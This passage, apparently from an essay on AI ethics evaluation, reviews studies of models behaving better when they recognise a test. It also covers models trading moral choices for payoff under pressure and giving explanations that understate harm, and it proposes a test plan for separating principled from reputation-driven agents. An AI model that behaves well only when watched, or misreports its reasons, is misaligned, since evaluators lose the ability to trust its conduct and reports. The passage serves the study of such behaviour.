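| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.4% |

A model would pass if its three figures were equal. Sonnet's rate fell by almost half when it was told that it was being evaluated, while Haiku's small drop could be due to chance. Both models spared nearly every animal when doing so counted towards the score, so they could have done better under the usual instructions.

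Removing morality from the list of scored goals had a larger effect. All six reasoning models with comparable runs then drove over at least 84% of the animals, and Terra went from 0.4% to 100%. Brazilek and colleagues do not settle whether the models had spared animals for the score or because the word "morality" reminded them that consequences matter. Any such reminder had a limited effect, since it made no significant difference to how much corn the models took from a neighbor's field, a choice that came with no warning or price.

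Telling a model that it is not being tested does not solve the problem, because the model may still infer that it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance. Evidence is mixed on whether this awareness changes their behavior. Altering it has shifted behavior in different directions in different models, while adding or deleting remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models had little or no effect.

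Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't help much either. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), which studied whether models would cover up crimes, put this question to some of them. GPT-5.2 answered yes in 7 out of 10 runs and was unsure in the other 3, but in some transcripts the model took the question itself as a sign of a test. The researchers could not determine whether the models had behaved well because they knew they were being tested. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares this problem with demand characteristics, the cues in human experiments to what the experimenter wants. Bardsley was also worried about these cues.

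Good conduct in a test that the model recognizes is therefore evidence only of how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching. Bad conduct is usually stronger evidence, since the model misbehaved despite any suspicion that it was being watched, but it isn't conclusive. DeepSeek V3.1 once reasoned that driving over an animal was acceptable because it was only a game, and it might be more careful if it were driving a real tractor.

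### Setting payoff against morality

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, put language models in games where the moral choice always lowered their own payoff. In one game, the model runs one of two companies that share 100 new users in a normal month, and it can train its product on users' data with or without respecting their privacy. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 50 new users. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, the scandal cuts the total to 60, and each gets 30. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

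The study covered nine models, two types of game and three moral stories, plus a neutral version of each game. The opponent either always cooperated or always defected, and in half the set-ups a low payoff ended the game early. The researchers gave the models no explicit goal, so any model that pursued profit did so without being told to. A model passes if it keeps choosing the moral option under all these conditions, and none did.

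| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when given the moral stories and less under the threat of an early end. Most models behaved best when they had signed a contract with a business partner and worst when the victims were users outside the game. Rewording the instructions for two of the models changed their scores by only about 2 points.

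These scores count cooperating with a constant defector as the moral choice, which is reasonable when the harm falls on users or the environment, but less so when the defector is the only person affected. The scores also don't carry over to other situations. GPT-4o mini, the most moral model by these scores, hit 98.8% of the animals in the farming game, where sparing one usually took 2 units of fuel that it didn't need.

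The conflict persists in newer models. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) had ten models post joke images about news events to win upvotes. Some of the images contained slurs, calls for violence or lies presented as fact. When the models learned that they had to reach a target to stay in the game, all ten chose harmful images more often, by 14.83 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%. Those percentages match 9 and 14 choices out of 23, so the figures for individual models are rough, but a rise in all ten is unlikely to be chance.

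Under pressure, the models also mentioned harm less often when explaining their choices. GPT-5.1 mentioned a harm or risk every time it chose a harmful image without pressure, but only 43% of the time under pressure. When models judged 92 of the images outside the game, they called 88% of them harmful, but under pressure they acknowledged harm for only 53% of the same images. A tester who relied on the models' explanations would therefore have found fewer problems as their conduct got worse.

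Other results from 2026 are better. In *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark that sets norms against business goals, most advanced models strongly resisted personal incentives to break a norm. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Claude Fable cooperated in 97.9% of the cases where cooperating was against its assigned interest, and Claude Opus did in 46.3%. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so they did not cooperate by mistake.

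### Right acts and wrong reasons

An agent can pass all of these tests with a bad moral ranking. A gang member who goes to prison rather than inform on his friends makes a large sacrifice, and he might do the same if nobody ever found out. The tests measure only how firmly he holds to his code. Testers also need a moral view of their own to score the answers. All nine models in the farming game killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and whether this is respect for the farmer's property or prejudice against wild animals is a moral question that testers can't settle by collecting more data.

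People also disagree about whether it is enough to do the right thing for the wrong reason. In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but Kant thought his action had no moral worth. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a drowning person does right even if he hopes to be paid. He thought the motive affects what we should think of the rescuer, but not whether the rescue was right.

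There are good reasons to take Mill's side. The customer pays a fair price whatever the shopkeeper's motive, and nobody can observe that motive directly. It is also unclear whether a machine has motives in Kant's sense.

The usual reply is that a person who acts rightly for the wrong reason does so only by coincidence. The shopkeeper, for example, has no business reason to be fair to a tourist who will never return. Mill's defenders can answer that this is a prediction about other cases, which can be tested, and that if the shopkeeper is fair in all of them, his customers have no complaint. But people sometimes care about the reason as well as the conduct. In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker described a hospital patient who learns that his friend visits only out of duty. The patient is disappointed because he wanted the friend's affection as well as his company. The example is also awkward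 for Kant, because the wrong reason in it is duty.

A car buyer does not need the seller's affection, and Mill seems right about what she owes him. But nobody can test every case, so a designer still has to care about the agent's reasons, which help predict what it will do in untested cases.

### A test plan for the car sale

Suppose three sellers all disclose the fault in the original sale:

- The first follows a constraint against deception and otherwise wants as much money as possible.
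- The second gives the buyer's gain a weight of 0.25 and counts deceiving him as a cost of 1,800.
- The third cares only about money, but thinks there is a 30% chance that a fraud would come to light and cost her 10,000 in lost trade, an expected loss of 3,000.

A tester can distinguish them with three more sales, changing one thing each time. In the first, the buyer would pay 7,000 for the car with the fault hidden. In the second, he would pay 5,000, but nobody could ever trace the fault to the seller. In the third, the scrapyard offers 3,100 instead of 1,000.

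| Sale | Constraint | Finite weight | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| Buyer would pay 7,000 | Disclose | Conceal | Conceal |
| Nobody could trace the fault | Disclose | Disclose | Conceal |
| Scrapyard offers 3,100 | Scrap | Disclose | Scrap |

At a price of 7,000, concealment is worth 7,000 − 0.25 × 3,500 − 1,800 = 4,325 to the second seller, compared with 3,125 for an honest sale. The third seller expects 7,000 − 3,000 = 4,000 from concealment, compared with 3,000 for an honest sale. Removing the risk of discovery then separates these two sellers, because the second seller's cost of 1,800 does not depend on getting caught. The higher scrapyard offer tests whether a seller cares about the buyer. The second seller turns down the extra 100 because the buyer's gain of 500 is worth 125 to her, while the seller with the constraint accepts it.

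A seller who discloses at 7,000 may have a constraint, but the second seller would also disclose if her cost were above 3,000. The tester can raise the price further, or ask what the seller would do if hiding the fault were the only way to save someone's life. A strict constraint forbids hiding it even then, while a finite cost may allow it, so the seller who would never hide the fault is not always the better one.

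The tester should add a sale in which the buyer is certain to spot the fault and walk away if the seller hides it. A seller who hides it anyway has misunderstood the situation. It is also worth offering the seller a free inspection of a car she has not examined. She can refuse under a constraint against stating known falsehoods, but not under one against leaving the buyer with a false belief that the seller could easily have corrected.

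If the seller is a program, the tester can run each sale hundreds of times, mixed in with ordinary business and without mentioning morality. Even 300 honest sales in a row don't rule out a fraud rate of 1%, because a program with that rate would complete them all honestly about 5% of the time. A program that is honest only to protect its reputation may treat every sale as if somebody were watching. It then calculates that any fraud would lose it the full 10,000, so it discloses the fault in the first three sales and scraps the car in the fourth, as the seller with the constraint does.
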